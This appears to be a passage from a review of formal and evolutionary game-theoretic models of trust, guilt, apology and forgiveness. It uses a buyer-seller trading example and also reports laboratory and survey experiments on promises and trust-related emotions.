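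The limit of one third assumes that the game has no known end and that the seller values distant rounds as much as the present one. If each round is followed by another with probability δ, the alternation limit becomes 1 − (T − R)/(δ(R − S)). When there is a 90 per cent chance of another order, the buyer can forgive only about 26 per cent of defections. When the chance is two thirds, it can forgive none, and below that even strict tit-for-tat doesn't deter cheating. *The Evolutionary Robustness of Forgiveness and Cooperation* (Dal Bó and Pujals, 2012) similarly assumes endless repetition, patient players and a small chance of error in every round. Errors matter to the theory because, without them, forgiving and unforgiving strategies behave identically towards a player that always cooperates.

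The derivation leaves out errors, which shift the limit slightly. The 97 per cent figure assumes that errors are independent, but if a flood closes the road for a month, several deliveries fail in a row and a generous buyer retaliates for about two thirds of them. It also matters whether the players agree about what happened. *Combination with anti-tit-for-tat* covers only errors in carrying out a move, which a player can notice in its own behaviour. A player using its strategy normally plays tit-for-tat, but after its own mistake it plays the opposite of the other player's last move until cooperation returns. This corrects errors without randomness and resists repeated exploitation. However, the player must know which move it intended, and the strategy can't correct a mistake that only the other player perceived.

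### Payoffs that depend on beliefs

In all these games, an outcome has a fixed value for each player. In 1989 the economists John Geanakoplos, David Pearce and Ennio Stacchetti introduced psychological games, in which an outcome's value can also depend on what the players believe. *Belief-Dependent Motivations and Psychological Game Theory* (Battigalli and Dufwenberg, 2020) gives the example of a traveller who tips taxi drivers exactly what she thinks they expect, because she would feel guilty about giving less. Her best tip changes with her guess about the driver's expectations, although any given tip costs her the same amount of money. The original theory used only the beliefs players hold before the game starts. *Dynamic psychological games* (Battigalli and Dufwenberg, 2009) extended it to beliefs that change during play.

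The traveller is guilt averse: she prefers not to let others down relative to what she thinks they expect. Battigalli and Dufwenberg (2007), in *Guilt in Games*, represent this preference by subtracting guilt from money. In a slightly simplified form, player i's utility is

u_i = π_i − θ_i × max(0, E_j[π_j] − π_j)

where π_i and π_j are what the two players receive, E_j[π_j] is what player j expected to receive, and θ_i is player i's sensitivity to guilt. The full version counts only the part of the shortfall that player i could have prevented, so a seller would feel no guilt about a flood.

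The formula can be applied to a small trust game. If the buyer doesn't order, each player gets 5. If it pays in advance, the seller can share the gains by shipping the parts, which gives each of them 10, or keep 14 and leave the buyer with nothing. Let q be the probability that the buyer assigns to sharing, so that a buyer who pays expects 10q. Sharing gives the seller a utility of 10. Keeping everything gives it 14 − 10θq. Sharing is therefore optimal when

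10 ≥ 14 − 10θq, which means θq ≥ 0.4.

A seller with θ below 0.4 never shares. With θ at 0.5, it shares if it thinks the buyer is at least 80 per cent sure of being treated fairly, and with θ at 2 the threshold falls to 20 per cent. The seller cannot observe the buyer's confidence, q, so it acts on its own estimate, which is a belief about the buyer's belief.

This gives promises a role that belief revision could not. Suppose θ is 0.5 and, after the missed delivery, the seller thinks q has fallen to 0.6. Keeping the money is then worth 11, so the seller would cheat again. If it promises to deliver next time and thinks this has raised q to 0.9, keeping the money is worth only 9.5, so it ships. The promise is credible partly because the buyer believes it. Charness and Dufwenberg tested this effect in the laboratory. But the same mechanism can prevent recovery, because a buyer that visibly expects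 to be cheated gives the seller less reason to feel guilty about cheating.

A buyer might also try to exploit guilt by expecting too much. *Trust and Guilt Aversion* (Battigalli, 2025) describes a version that caps expectations at a "legitimate limit", such as an equal share of the largest available total.

The effect of expectations depends on the seller's motive. If the seller wants to repay kindness rather than avoid guilt, a higher q makes it less inclined to share, because a buyer that pays while expecting to be cheated seems generous, whereas one that is sure of getting 10 is just making a good deal. So a modeller who knows the seller's beliefs also needs to know its motive.

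### Why several equilibria remain

*Expectation vs. Reality* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues, 2024) uses the standard solution for such games, psychological Nash equilibrium, in which everyone's beliefs are correct and nobody can gain by changing strategy while those beliefs stay fixed. When θ is 0.5, the trust game has three kinds of equilibrium.

| What the buyer expects | What the buyer does | What the seller does if paid |
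|---|---|---|
| Certain sharing (q = 1) | Pays | Shares |
| Sharing with probability 0.8 | Pays | Shares 80 per cent of the time |
| No sharing (q = 0) | Doesn't pay | Keeps everything |

Without guilt, the model predicts that the buyer never pays. Adding guilt allows trade, but the same payoffs and θ also allow occasional cheating or no trade at all, so an observer who knows them still cannot predict whether the buyer will return.

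The same problem arises in other games. Battigalli and Dufwenberg (2007) show that when players move simultaneously and nothing depends on chance, any equilibrium in non-random moves among players without guilt remains an equilibrium however strong their guilt becomes. Everyone in it gets what they expect, so nobody lets anyone down. Battigalli and Dufwenberg also prove that, in games without chance, strong enough guilt can support any outcome that cannot be changed without leaving somebody worse off. In the prisoner's dilemma with Axelrod's payoffs, defecting against a player who expects 3 gives 5 − 3θ, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium once θ is at least 2/3, but mutual defection remains one too.

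*Social Preferences and Cooperation* (2026) finds that several equilibria also persist among players who dislike unequal outcomes. It uses "guilt" to mean a dislike of getting more than others.

The seller can narrow down the possibilities by considering why the buyer paid. The buyer could have had 5 by not ordering, so a buyer that cares only about money pays only if 10q is at least 5. The seller can infer that q is at least 0.5, and that keeping the money would cause it guilt of at least 5θ. If θ is above 0.8, the seller shares. A buyer that foresees this reasoning pays, and only the equilibrium with certain sharing remains. Battigalli calculates that a buyer that doesn't know θ should pay if it thinks there is more than an even chance that θ is above 0.8.

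This argument is weaker when the buyer depends heavily on the seller, because payment is then a poor signal of trust. If a buyer with no other supplier would get only 1 by not ordering, paying shows only that q is at least 0.1, and the seller can be relied on to share only if θ is above 4.

A designer can also choose among equilibria with a criterion such as total utility. Kwiatkowska and colleagues built this kind of selection into PRISM-games, a program that solves and checks models of interacting agents. In one of their examples, from Geanakoplos and colleagues, an author's proposal goes at random to one of two reviewers. One always rejects it. The other is more willing to accept when it thinks the author is confident, and there are three equilibria, in which it accepts always, never or a third of the time. "Always" and "never" tie for the highest total utility, so a designer can't use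 total utility to choose between them. Even without a tie, the designer would learn what agents should do, which may differ from what existing agents will do.

Otherwise, the modeller has to measure beliefs. Some economists object that beliefs are only a device for describing choices, so there is nothing to measure. In their 2020 survey, Battigalli and Dufwenberg reply that this view conflicts with introspection, the way people use language and some experimental evidence. They accept that measuring beliefs well is difficult. Beliefs are easier to measure in a program that stores explicit probabilities.

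### Guilt about one's own standards

Under the guilt formula, a seller that thinks the buyer expects nothing can cheat without feeling guilty. Battigalli and Dufwenberg also define "guilt from blame", in which a player cares how much others think the player meant to let them down, so anonymity matters. In their example, Ann and Bob each decide whether to steal from Cleo, who sees only that her money has gone. For some levels of guilt, neither stealing is an equilibrium under the original definition but not under guilt from blame, because Cleo could not be sure whom to blame for a theft.

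Other theories connect guilt with a person's own moral standards. Gaudou, Lorini and Mayor (2013), in *Moral Guilt*, distinguish this moral guilt from guilt about other people's opinions or expectations. Lorini (2017), in *A Formal Theory of Moral Agents*, presents a logic of moral agents alongside a game-theoretic account of moral guilt. In the logic, an agent's preferences combine its desires with its moral values, and a moral sensitivity determines how much weight the values get. The logic does not define guilt, but the game-theoretic account does. Each outcome s of a game has a degree of ideality I(s), and agent i's guilt is

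Guilt_i(s) = κ_i × (the highest I that i could have achieved, given what the others did − I(s))

where κ_i is the agent's sensitivity to the norm. The agent's utility is its ordinary payoff minus this guilt.

The formula resembles a graded version of Guiraud and colleagues' definition of guilt, which is also based on responsibility for violating one's own ideals. Lorini replaces the yes-or-no ideal with a number and measures responsibility by how much better the agent could have done.

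Lorini uses a fairness norm based on the philosopher John Rawls, which judges an outcome by what the worst-off player gets. With Axelrod's payoffs and the same κ for both players, the prisoner's dilemma becomes:

| | Seller cooperates | Seller defects |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer cooperates | 3, 3 | −κ, 5 − 3κ |
| Buyer defects | 5 − 3κ, −κ | 1, 1 |

Mutual cooperation is an equilibrium once κ is at least 2/3, the same threshold as for guilt about expectations. Mutual defection also remains an equilibrium, because a player who cooperated alone would only lower the worst-off player's payoff from 1 to 0. An exploited cooperator therefore feels guilt of degree κ about its own loss, which is odd because most people would call that regret.

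The two theories of guilt differ more in the trust game. If the seller keeps the money, the buyer gets 0 instead of 10, so the seller's moral guilt is 10κ whatever the buyer expected. If κ is above 0.4, the seller shares once the buyer has paid, and a buyer that knows this pays. Moral guilt gives a single prediction here, while guilt about expectations gave several. An experimenter could compare the theories by changing only what the seller thinks the buyer expects.

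The prediction also depends on the norm. Gaudou and colleagues consider an alternative, based on the work of the economist John Harsanyi, that judges an outcome by the sum of everyone's payoffs. Under this norm, players in the prisoner's dilemma feel guilty about mutual defection, because cooperating alone would have raised the total from 2 to 5. With κ above 2, cooperation is best whatever the other player does, so mutual defection is no longer an equilibrium. But a seller with this norm and a κ above 2 would keep shipping parts to a buyer that never paid. Lorini and Mühlenbernd (2018) developed the fairness model further and studied whether this kind of guilt survives when populations learn and evolve.

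### Whether a strategy forgives anything

If forgiveness means cooperating after a defection, generous tit-for-tat forgives up to a third of the time. *Forgiveness Math*, a *Discover* magazine article on Nowak and Sigmund's research, calls it a "theory of forgiveness". *Forgiver triumphs in alternating Prisoner's Dilemma* (2013) also treats forgiveness as a pattern of moves, and concludes that forgiving helps when players make mistakes and cooperation is valuable, but can be exploited when cooperation is worth little. Theorists can identify this kind of forgiveness from a record of moves and calculate how much of it is safe.

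From a socio-cognitive point of view, however, generous tit-for-tat forgives no more than plain tit-for-tat, because it resumes cooperation at random, without any belief about a wrong. Win-stay, lose-shift fits the behavioural definition even less well. It repeats its last move if that earned a high payoff and otherwise switches, so it cooperates after mutual defection only because defecting earned a low one. If it defects by mistake against a player that always cooperates, it earns 5 and keeps defecting.

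The objection affects predictions of the buyer's behaviour. After a missed delivery, a buyer playing generous tit-for-tat is equally likely to cooperate whether the cause was a flood or a theft, and whether or not the seller apologised. It is as likely to forgive a tenth offence as a first. A buyer that forgave in the philosophers' sense could treat these cases differently.

A game-theoretic strategy can take flood reports, apologies and past offences as inputs, and any socio-cognitive model that a program can run amounts to such a strategy. The designer must still decide how each input should affect the next move, and beliefs about the seller's abilities and intentions give the designer a reason to treat a flood differently from a theft.

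Psychological games can include some of those beliefs. In a model of anger that Battigalli and Dufwenberg developed with Alec Smith, a player's frustration is the amount by which its original expected payoff exceeds the best it can still expect. A buyer that was 90 per cent sure of getting 10, and now gets nothing, has a frustration of 9. A frustrated player wants to harm whoever it blames. Depending on the version of the model, it blames everyone, only those who could have prevented the loss, or only those who intended it.

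A buyer that blames only intentions would excuse the seller on learning about the flood. Forgiving a theft is different, because the buyer would have to keep believing that the seller intended the loss while becoming less inclined to punish the seller. The model represents that inclination with a fixed parameter, the buyer's sensitivity to anger. If an apology could lower this parameter, the buyer could stop retaliating and still count the next theft as a second offence.

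## Evolutionary simulations of trust, apology and guilt

A buyer that calms down whenever the seller apologises is easy to exploit if the seller loses nothing by apologising. Whether such buyers would last in a market depends on the other strategies they meet there. Evolutionary game theorists study this by letting strategies compete in a population and recording which ones spread.

### How the method works

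In most of the models below, a population of about 100 players starts with a fixed list of strategies. The players meet in a repeated game, and each player's average payoff measures its success. Then one player, A, compares itself with another, B, and copies B's strategy with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−β(f_B − f_A)))

where f_A and f_B are their payoffs and β is the strength of selection. If B earns 1 more than A, then A copies B with a probability of 52 per cent when β is 0.1 and 73 per cent when β is 1. Players therefore sometimes copy a worse strategy, and a bad strategy can spread by luck.

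Copying alone eventually leaves everyone with the same strategy, so modellers add mutations, in which a player switches to another strategy at random. They usually assume that mutations are so rare that one strategy takes over before the next mutation occurs, so no more than two strategies compete at once. They calculate the probability that a single mutant takes over each uniform population, and use these probabilities to work out the share of time that the population spends with each strategy in the long run. A "frequency" of 60 per cent therefore means that the whole population uses the strategy for 60 per cent of the time, not that 60 per cent of players use it at any moment.

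In a large population, selection favours strategy X over strategy Y if X earns more than Y when half the players use each. Game theorists then call X risk-dominant.

### Trust as reduced checking

A player using tit-for-tat has to find out the other player's last move, which can be expensive. A buyer, for example, may have to test every part to learn whether the seller sent good ones. *When to (or not to) trust intelligent machines* (Han, Perret and Powers, 2020) includes this cost and treats trust as a way to reduce it. Its trusting player starts with tit-for-tat and checks every move. Once it has seen three more cooperative moves than defections, it cooperates unconditionally and checks in only a quarter of rounds. If it then catches a defection, it goes back to tit-for-tat. It competes with tit-for-tat, unconditional cooperators, unconditional defectors and an exploiter, which cooperates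 until the other player should trust it and then always defects.

In the standard game, each player gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. A player that defects against a cooperator gets 2, and the cooperator gets −1. A game lasts 50 rounds on average, and each check subtracts 0.25 from the checking player's payoff. Two tit-for-tat players check every round, so each gets 0.75 a round, compared with about 0.93 for each of two trusting players.

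The trusting strategy is the most common when a check lowers a player's payoff by between 0 and 0.3. Tit-for-tat does about as well when the deduction is 0, but it declines quickly as the deduction grows. When the deduction is large, unconditional defection prevails. Adding the trusting player and the exploiter to the other three strategies increases cooperation even when a check lowers the payoff about as much as cooperating does.

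Trust does better in long games. Han and colleagues also vary the stakes by multiplying all the payoffs while keeping the cost of checking fixed. In games of about 20 rounds, trust succeeds at medium stakes. If the payoffs are a tenth of their usual size, checking isn't worth its cost and defectors prevail. If they are a thousand times larger, the exploiter prevails because the trusting player has too few rounds to recover what it loses when first cheated. In longer games, trust can remain the most common strategy even at high stakes. However, the copying rule depends on β multiplied by the difference in payoffs, so raising the payoffs a thousandfold also makes players copy the more successful strategy almost every time. This stronger selection, rather than the stakes themselves, may explain some of the exploiter's success.

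Trusting players can also be exploited if they check too rarely. If they check once every four rounds, an exploiter can defect about four times before it is caught. Those defections earn it about 8, whereas continuing to cooperate for the remaining 47 rounds would earn about 44 after checking costs. By the same calculation, a lone exploiter among trusting players does better than they do only if they check less than about once in 29 rounds, or about once in 10 in a 20-round game. In the simulations, players that check very rarely lose to tit-for-tat when checking costs are low, to the exploiter when they are intermediate and to unconditional defectors when they are high. At low checking costs, players that trust carelessly can even reduce cooperation, because they allow exploiters to spread.

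Perret, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling trust from cooperation*, also tested the same strategies in the snowdrift game, where each player does best by doing the opposite of the other, and the stag hunt, where each does best by cooperating if the other does. Trust is common in all three games, but it increases cooperation mainly when defecting against a cooperator is very profitable. It has little effect in the stag hunt, because unconditional cooperators, who never give up payoff to check, take over once cooperation is established. A model that treated sending money or cooperating as trust could not have shown this difference.

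Trust is more useful when players make mistakes. A trusting player misses an accidental defection in any round it does not check, so it does not retaliate as tit-for-tat would. In the prisoner's dilemma, trust increases cooperation most when 2 to 3 per cent of moves are mistakes. With mistakes, trust also helps in the stag hunt. The effect resembles that of generous tit-for-tat, but the trusting player does not forgive the defection, because it never learns of it.

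An observer can easily measure, in both people and programs, whether one agent checks on another less often. But unconditional defectors never check, and neither does a buyer that has given up on the seller. Perret and colleagues therefore count a strategy as trusting only if it checks at first and does so less after seeing cooperation. An experimenter who sees an agent checking less also needs to know whether it is still cooperating.

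*Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) models AI users and developers as separate populations. Users decide whether to adopt a system and how often to check it, and developers choose whether to pay the extra cost of making it safe. One kind of user checks less after a run of safe behaviour. Another stops using the system after a run of unsafe behaviour and, out of distrust, then checks it only occasionally.

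In one set of calculations, Bashir and colleagues assume very large populations and a penalty for unsafe systems below the cost of safety. With low-cost checks, developers converge on safe systems. At a cost of 0.5 per check, the populations cycle. Users stop checking once developers behave well, developers then switch to unsafe systems, and more vigilant users become common until safety recovers. At a cost of 1, adoption collapses and developers remain unsafe. Bashir and colleagues conclude that widespread use of safe systems requires penalties larger than the cost of safety, and checks that cost little enough for users to make them at least occasionally.

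In these cycles, cooperation stops and starts again across a population as different strategies become common. The models predict less recovery within a single relationship. In Perret and colleagues' model, a player that loses trust never regains it. It may cooperate again as a tit-for-tat player, but it checks every round from then on.

### How much an apology must cost

*Apology and forgiveness evolve to resolve failures in cooperative agreements* (Martinez-Vaquero, Han and colleagues, 2015) studies players that can agree in advance to cooperate in every round. Cooperating costs a player 1 and gives the other player 2. Proposing an agreement costs 0.25, and a player that breaks one pays the other 4 in compensation. Games last 10 rounds on average, and players sometimes make the opposite of their intended move.

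A strategy specifies whether a player proposes, accepts or refuses agreements, whether it keeps them, and what it does after one ends. If players make mistakes in 10 per cent of moves and any defection ends the agreement, an agreement lasts fewer than four rounds on average.

Without apologies, the most successful players propose agreements, keep them, and defect in every remaining round once an agreement is broken. This strategy, which Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues call revenge, does better than returning to tit-for-tat or refusing to play on, even though the defection that ended the agreement may have been a mistake. Players who take revenge stop giving up their own payoff to help someone who broke an agreement, which also makes breaking one less attractive. The population still cooperates more than it would without agreements. When players cannot make agreements, tit-for-tat is the most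 important strategy as long as mistakes are rare.

Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues then let a player that has defected apologise by paying the other player an amount γ. In the basic version, the other player forgives if and only if it receives an apology, and the agreement then continues. The table shows how the results depend on γ when the error rate is 10 per cent and players are free to continue after an agreement fails.

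| Cost of the apology | What prevails |
|---|---|
| Less than 1, the cost of cooperating | Players who make agreements, defect every round and apologise every time |
| Between 1 and 4, the compensation for breaking an agreement | Players who keep agreements and apologise for mistakes, at their most common |
| From 4 to about 7 | The same players, but less often |
| More than about 7 | Players who take revenge and do not apologise |

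The lower limit on γ follows from the payoffs. Against a player that keeps the agreement, an honest partner earns 2 − 1 = 1 a round. A cheat that defects and apologises earns 2 − γ, so cheating earns more whenever γ is less than 1. The limit is slightly higher for a cheat that only accepts agreements, because the other player bears the cost of proposing them. Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues calculate this limit as the cost of cooperating plus three quarters of the cost of proposing, or about 1.19 here.

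An honest player, who pays for an apology only after a mistake, can therefore afford one that would ruin a cheat, who pays every round. This gives the buyer a test of sincerity that the belief revision systems lacked. Suppose the seller saves 100 euros by not shipping the parts. If it attaches 50 euros to its apology, it is still 50 euros better off and could do the same every month. If it attaches 150 euros, it has no reason to repeat the offence. The buyer needs a good estimate of what the seller saved, but it does not have to know what the seller was thinking. By this test, an apology that costs a language model almost nothing to write is very little evidence of sincerity.

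When γ, the amount offered with an apology, is below 1, the population cooperates less than it does with revenge alone, because cheats can exploit the promise of forgiveness. Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues also let players choose how much to offer and how much to demand before forgiving. Selection favours amounts in the same range as before, and players that demand more than they would offer always do badly.

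*Employing AI to Better Understand Our Morals*, which reviews related models, reports that apologies are uncommon between players who have made no commitments to each other. For example, a seller who never promised delivery has less reason to make a costly apology.

Forgiveness here means only that the agreement continues after a payment. The tenth apology works as well as the first, whereas in Vasalou and Pitt's model the earlier offences would count against the seller. The payment also combines apologising and making amends, which Vasalou and Pitt treat separately. The simulations therefore support a prediction about compensation more directly than one about verbal apologies.

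### Guilt that harms the guilty

In *Social Manifestation of Guilt Leads to Stable Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems*, Pereira, Lenaerts and colleagues (2017) model guilt as self-punishment. Each player has a counter that goes up by 1 when the player does something it considers wrong. When the counter reaches the player's threshold, the player may give up some of its payoff, the guilt cost γ, to bring the counter down. This benefits nobody else. In the psychological games described earlier, players avoid wrongdoing because they expect to feel guilty, but here they punish themselves after doing wrong.

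The main strategy defects in the first round, incurs a guilt cost that lowers its payoff, and cooperates from then on. Its competitors include unconditional cooperators, defectors that feel no guilt, and defectors that incur the guilt cost but keep defecting. Pereira and colleagues compare private guilt, which a player feels after every defection, with shared guilt, which it feels only if the other player cooperated or also showed guilt. The table gives average payoffs per round over 10 rounds, using the same game payoffs as Han and colleagues and a guilt cost of 1.1.

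| Pairing | Private guilt | Shared guilt |
|---|---|---|
| Guilty player against a guiltless defector | −1.01 | 0 |
| Guiltless defector against a guilty player | 1.80 | 0 |
| Guilty player against another guilty player | 0.79 | 0.79 |

With private guilt, the guilty player starts cooperating after the first round, and the guiltless defector exploits it in the remaining nine. Guiltless defectors dominate at every guilt cost that Pereira and colleagues report. With shared guilt, the guilty player keeps defecting against a guiltless one, so it is not exploited, and it still cooperates with other guilty players.

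Shared guilt has an advantage over both kinds of defector when

c < γ < (Ω − 1)(b − c)

where c is the cost of cooperating, b is the benefit to the other player and Ω is the number of rounds. If guilt costs less than c, it is cheaper to keep defecting and pay for the guilt than to cooperate. This is the same lower limit as for apologies, for the same reason. The upper limit is what a guilty player gains from mutual cooperation in the remaining rounds. In the example, γ must be between 1 and 9.

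In the full simulations, however, guilty players are the most common only when γ is between about 1 and 1.5, or between about 1 and 5 if the benefit of cooperating is four times its cost instead of twice. The formula covers only contests with defectors. Guilty players can disappear even though they beat every kind of defector in a direct contest, because unconditional cooperators never lose payoff to guilt and so have an advantage over them once γ is above c. After unconditional cooperators take over, guiltless defectors can easily replace them.

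Shared guilt also requires players to detect guilt in others, which Pereira and colleagues assume they can do reliably and without losing any payoff. Cimpeanu, Pereira and Han (2023), in *Co-evolution of Social and Non-Social Guilt*, deduct some payoff for detecting guilt and let private and shared guilt compete. If everyone can meet everyone else, private guilt dies out and shared guilt survives only when the deduction is small. Players with private guilt avoid the deduction and can displace those with shared guilt, but guiltless defectors then displace them.

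The results change when players interact only with their neighbours in a network. Cimpeanu and colleagues use a grid in which each player has four neighbours, and networks in which a few players have many connections. Guilty players can form clusters in which they mostly meet cooperators and one another. If this protects them sufficiently from defectors, even private guilt can survive. It becomes fairly common when a few players are highly connected and cooperation is very beneficial.

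In *When It's Good to Feel Bad*, Rosenstock and O'Connor (2018) connect guilt with apology. Their guilt-prone player intends to cooperate, apologises when it defects by mistake, and forgives others who apologise. If the other player defects without a successful apology, the guilt-prone player defects from then on. A faker always defects and always apologises, but its apologies convince others only with probability p. Each player gets a payoff of 2 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection. If only one player defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0.

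Rosenstock and O'Connor use a different version of the evolutionary method, with no random copying or mutation. Strategies that earn more than average become more common until the population stops changing. To measure how easily guilt can evolve, they start from 10,000 mixtures of strategies and count how many end with everyone guilt-prone. Apologising reduces an agent's payoff. In games of 20 rounds on average, with mistakes in 1 per cent of moves, the size of reduction that most helps guilt evolve depends on how well fakers can imitate guilt. Of the sizes they try, 0.4 works best when fake apologies succeed 95 per cent of the time, and 0.2 works best at 90 per cent. When fakes succeed less often, any reduction makes guilt less likely to evolve.

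These costs are all below 1, the amount a player gains by defecting in this game, so under Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues' rule, cheats could exploit the apologies. In their model a cheat's apology always works, but here a faker eventually fails to convince the other player and permanently loses that player's cooperation. The more reliably players can recognise false apologies, the less a sincere apology needs to cost.

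Rosenstock and O'Connor state that "guilt-prone" describes a pattern of behaviour, which a player could show without feeling guilty. Their argument about the emotion also relies on a premise from psychology, that guilt makes people apologise and make amends. If that is true, conditions that favour the behaviour also favour guilt. The premise would need separate evidence for a program, because a designer can program it to apologise after every defection.

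### How much depends on the strategies admitted

Whether a disposition survives in these simulations depends on assumptions about payoffs, errors and competitors. The results don't establish that people or programs have the disposition. A purchasing agent, for example, may never have competed in such a population, and might check every delivery because its designer told it to. The models are more useful for making predictions, such as that agents which check less after good experience will reduce checking further as checks become more expensive.

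In *Picking strategies in games of cooperation*, García and Traulsen (2025) warn that modellers usually choose a few competing strategies by hand, and that this choice can considerably change the outcome when there is noise and more than one possible equilibrium. They recommend including all computationally equivalent strategies, modelling the interaction explicitly in economic terms, and connecting models with general facts about behaviour.

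None of the five strategies in the trust models checks at random from the first round. A player that did so would lose less of its payoff to early checks but more to unconditional defectors. The simulations therefore show that checking less can raise a player's payoff, but not how much of the benefit depends on first waiting for a run of cooperation. Perret and colleagues also fix the number of cooperative moves needed for trust and the rate of checking afterwards, and suggest letting both evolve. The exploiter also has the advantage of knowing exactly when the other player begins to trust it, which Han and colleagues describe as the worst case for trust.

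Rosenstock and O'Connor tested one such change by adding grim trigger, a strategy that never accepts an apology. If apologizing lowers a player's payoff only slightly, adding grim trigger makes guilt more likely to evolve, because grim trigger hurts defectors and fakers most. If apologizing lowers the payoff a lot, adding grim trigger makes guilt less likely to evolve, because grim trigger itself does so well.

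The assumption of rare mutations may also affect the results. In simulations of several sets of reciprocal strategies, *Mutation enhances cooperation in direct reciprocity* (2023) found that intermediate mutation rates support cooperation where it would otherwise be unlikely. The resulting mix of strategies destabilises populations of defectors but leaves cooperative ones stable. Nowak (2026), in *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas*, found nearly full cooperation in large populations with fairly strong selection and intermediate to high mutation rates, even when the cost of cooperating was more than 99 per cent of the benefit. If reciprocity alone can achieve this, then trust, apology and guilt may add less cooperation than the models with rare mutations suggest. Trust could still help when checking is costly, since reciprocal players need to know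 what the others did.

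## Experiments with people

The definitions of trust, guilt and forgiveness draw on human psychology, so researchers first looked for these dispositions in people.

### Judging emotions in a story

The logic of Bonnefon, Longin and Nguyen implies that betrayed trust leads to anger and that mistaken distrust leads to gratitude. To test both links, Bonnefon and colleagues ran an online survey of 100 people. Each participant read eight versions of a story in which a marketing director, Mr. Boss, asks Mr. Support to leave a financial report on his desk by the next morning. The versions differed in whether Mr. Boss thinks Mr. Support intends to prepare the report, whether he thinks Mr. Support is able to, and whether the report is there in the morning. Stories in which Mr. Boss believed Mr. Support had both the intention and the ability counted as trust, and the rest as distrust. Participants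 rated on a six-point scale how strongly Mr. Boss would feel each of seven emotions.

*A Logical Framework for Trust-Related Emotions* (Bonnefon, Longin and Nguyen, 2009) reports ratings for three more emotions, apparently from the same survey. About 70 per cent of the participants answered in Vietnamese and the rest in French. The table gives the average ratings from both papers.

| Emotion | Trust, report arrives | Distrust, report arrives | Trust, no report | Distrust, no report |
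|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 1.1 | 1.2 | 3.9 | 2.7 |
| Disappointment | 1.1 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.2 |
| Gratitude | 3.7 | 4.3 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Relief | 2.8 | 3.6 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Satisfaction | 4.9 | 4.6 | 1.1 | 1.4 |

The prediction about anger held clearly, as did the predictions that failed trust brings disappointment and mistaken distrust brings relief. Trust also made success slightly more satisfying. The evidence for gratitude is weaker than the paper reports. It gives p < .01, but its test statistic, F(1, 98) = 3.2, corresponds to a p of about .08, above the usual cut-off of .05. The pattern was clearer when Bonnefon and colleagues separated the reasons for distrust. Participants expected more gratitude when the report arrived if Mr. Boss had doubted Mr. Support's intention, but doubts about Mr. Support's ability made no significant difference.

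Neither of the earlier definitions of anger quite fits these ratings. In the logic the survey was meant to test, a buyer is angry whether or not it expected the seller to deliver, but participants thought trust made a considerable difference. Under the definition of Adam and colleagues, someone who expected the failure cannot be angry, yet the rating for distrust and no report was 2.7, well above the 1.2 for distrust and success. A better definition would make anger a matter of degree and let the belief about intention increase it.

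A written scenario can show what people think someone would feel, which is useful for a program that has to anticipate a user's reaction. Bonnefon and colleagues describe their result as capturing the intuitions of lay users. The method can't show what people actually feel or do next, and nobody asked participants whether Mr. Boss would give Mr. Support another report to write. Each participant also saw all eight versions, which differed by only a few words, so they could easily notice which details were supposed to matter.

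Imagined reactions can also be wrong. Scientific American's *Apologies Fail to Live Up to Our Expectations* describes a rigged trust game in which participants could send €10 to a partner, who supposedly received three times as much and returned only €5. Some participants then received a written apology, while others only imagined one. People expected more from an apology than it delivered.

### Apologies and reasons to forgive

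Vasalou, Hopfensitz and Pitt (2008), in *In praise of forgiveness*, tested whether people recover their trust after a real offence in an online exchange. They were interested in offenders who act unintentionally or out of character, whom an ordinary reputation system treats much like cheats. They compared three systems:

- a reputation system
- the same system with a forum that could show the victim an apology from the offender
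- the second system with a "forgiveness" component, which gave the victim information showing that the offender was trustworthy in the system's judgement.

An apology restored trust only after the offender cooperated in a later interaction. The forgiveness component restored trust both immediately and in the later interaction.

The result for apologies is consistent with victims treating a free apology as weak evidence and waiting for better evidence. This is a problem in trading, because a buyer that has stopped ordering gets no further deliveries by which to judge the seller. The forgiveness component could solve this by leading the buyer to place one more order.

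It is less clear whether the victims forgave anyone. The experiment measured trust, and the component supplied evidence of reliability, so a victim could trust the offender more while resenting the offence as much as before. Vasalou and Pitt's own model treats forgiving an offender and trusting it again as separate. The component still applies a formal model fairly directly. Vasalou's 2008 doctoral thesis, *The role of emotions in online social dilemmas*, describes using a formal framework for forgiveness to build a mechanism that gives victims reasons to forgive.

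Vasalou also argues that some online settings make people less aware of themselves and therefore less likely to feel shame, guilt or embarrassment. In another experiment in the thesis, a mechanism that activated these emotions led offenders to reverse their behaviour.

### Promises and guilt

Guilt aversion predicts more exactly that a seller is more likely to ship the more it thinks the buyer expects. *Promises and Partnership* (Charness and Dufwenberg, 2006) tested this with 230 pairs of participants at the University of California, Santa Barbara. Player A could stay out, which gave both players $5, or go in and leave the decision to player B. B could then take $14 and leave A with nothing, or take $10 and roll a die, which gave A $12 unless it came up 1. On average, these payoffs match those of the small trust game described earlier. Because of the die, an A who received nothing couldn't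 tell whether B had taken the $14 or rolled a 1, much like a buyer that doesn't know whether there was a flood.

In some sessions, one player could first write the other a message. In others, staying out paid each player $7. The table shows the percentage of players who made each choice.

| Value of staying out | Who could write | A went in | B rolled | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | Nobody | 56 | 44 | 20 |
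| $5 | B | 74 | 67 | 50 |
| $5 | A | 67 | 39 | 26 |
| $7 | Nobody | 23 | 25 | 8 |
| $7 | B | 47 | 49 | 31 |

Messages from B increased cooperation by both players, apparently because of promises. Among the Bs who could write, 79 per cent of those who promised to roll did so, compared with 33 per cent of those who made no promise. Players who cared only about money would never roll, and messages would make no difference to them.

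After the players had chosen, Charness and Dufwenberg asked each B to guess how likely the As who went in had thought a roll was, and paid for accurate guesses. When staying out was worth $5 and there were no messages, Bs who rolled guessed 54 per cent on average and Bs who didn't roll guessed 40 per cent. When B could send a message, the averages were 73 and 45 per cent. Bs who rolled gave higher guesses on average in all five versions, as guilt aversion predicts. A wish to repay kindness would predict the opposite.

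However, promises changed behaviour much more than they changed these guesses. Bs who promised guessed 63 per cent on average, only 8 percentage points higher than those who did not, but they were 46 points more likely to roll. Some of this gap may arise because people who already meant to roll were more willing to promise it, but the gap also suggests that a promise does more than raise expectations.

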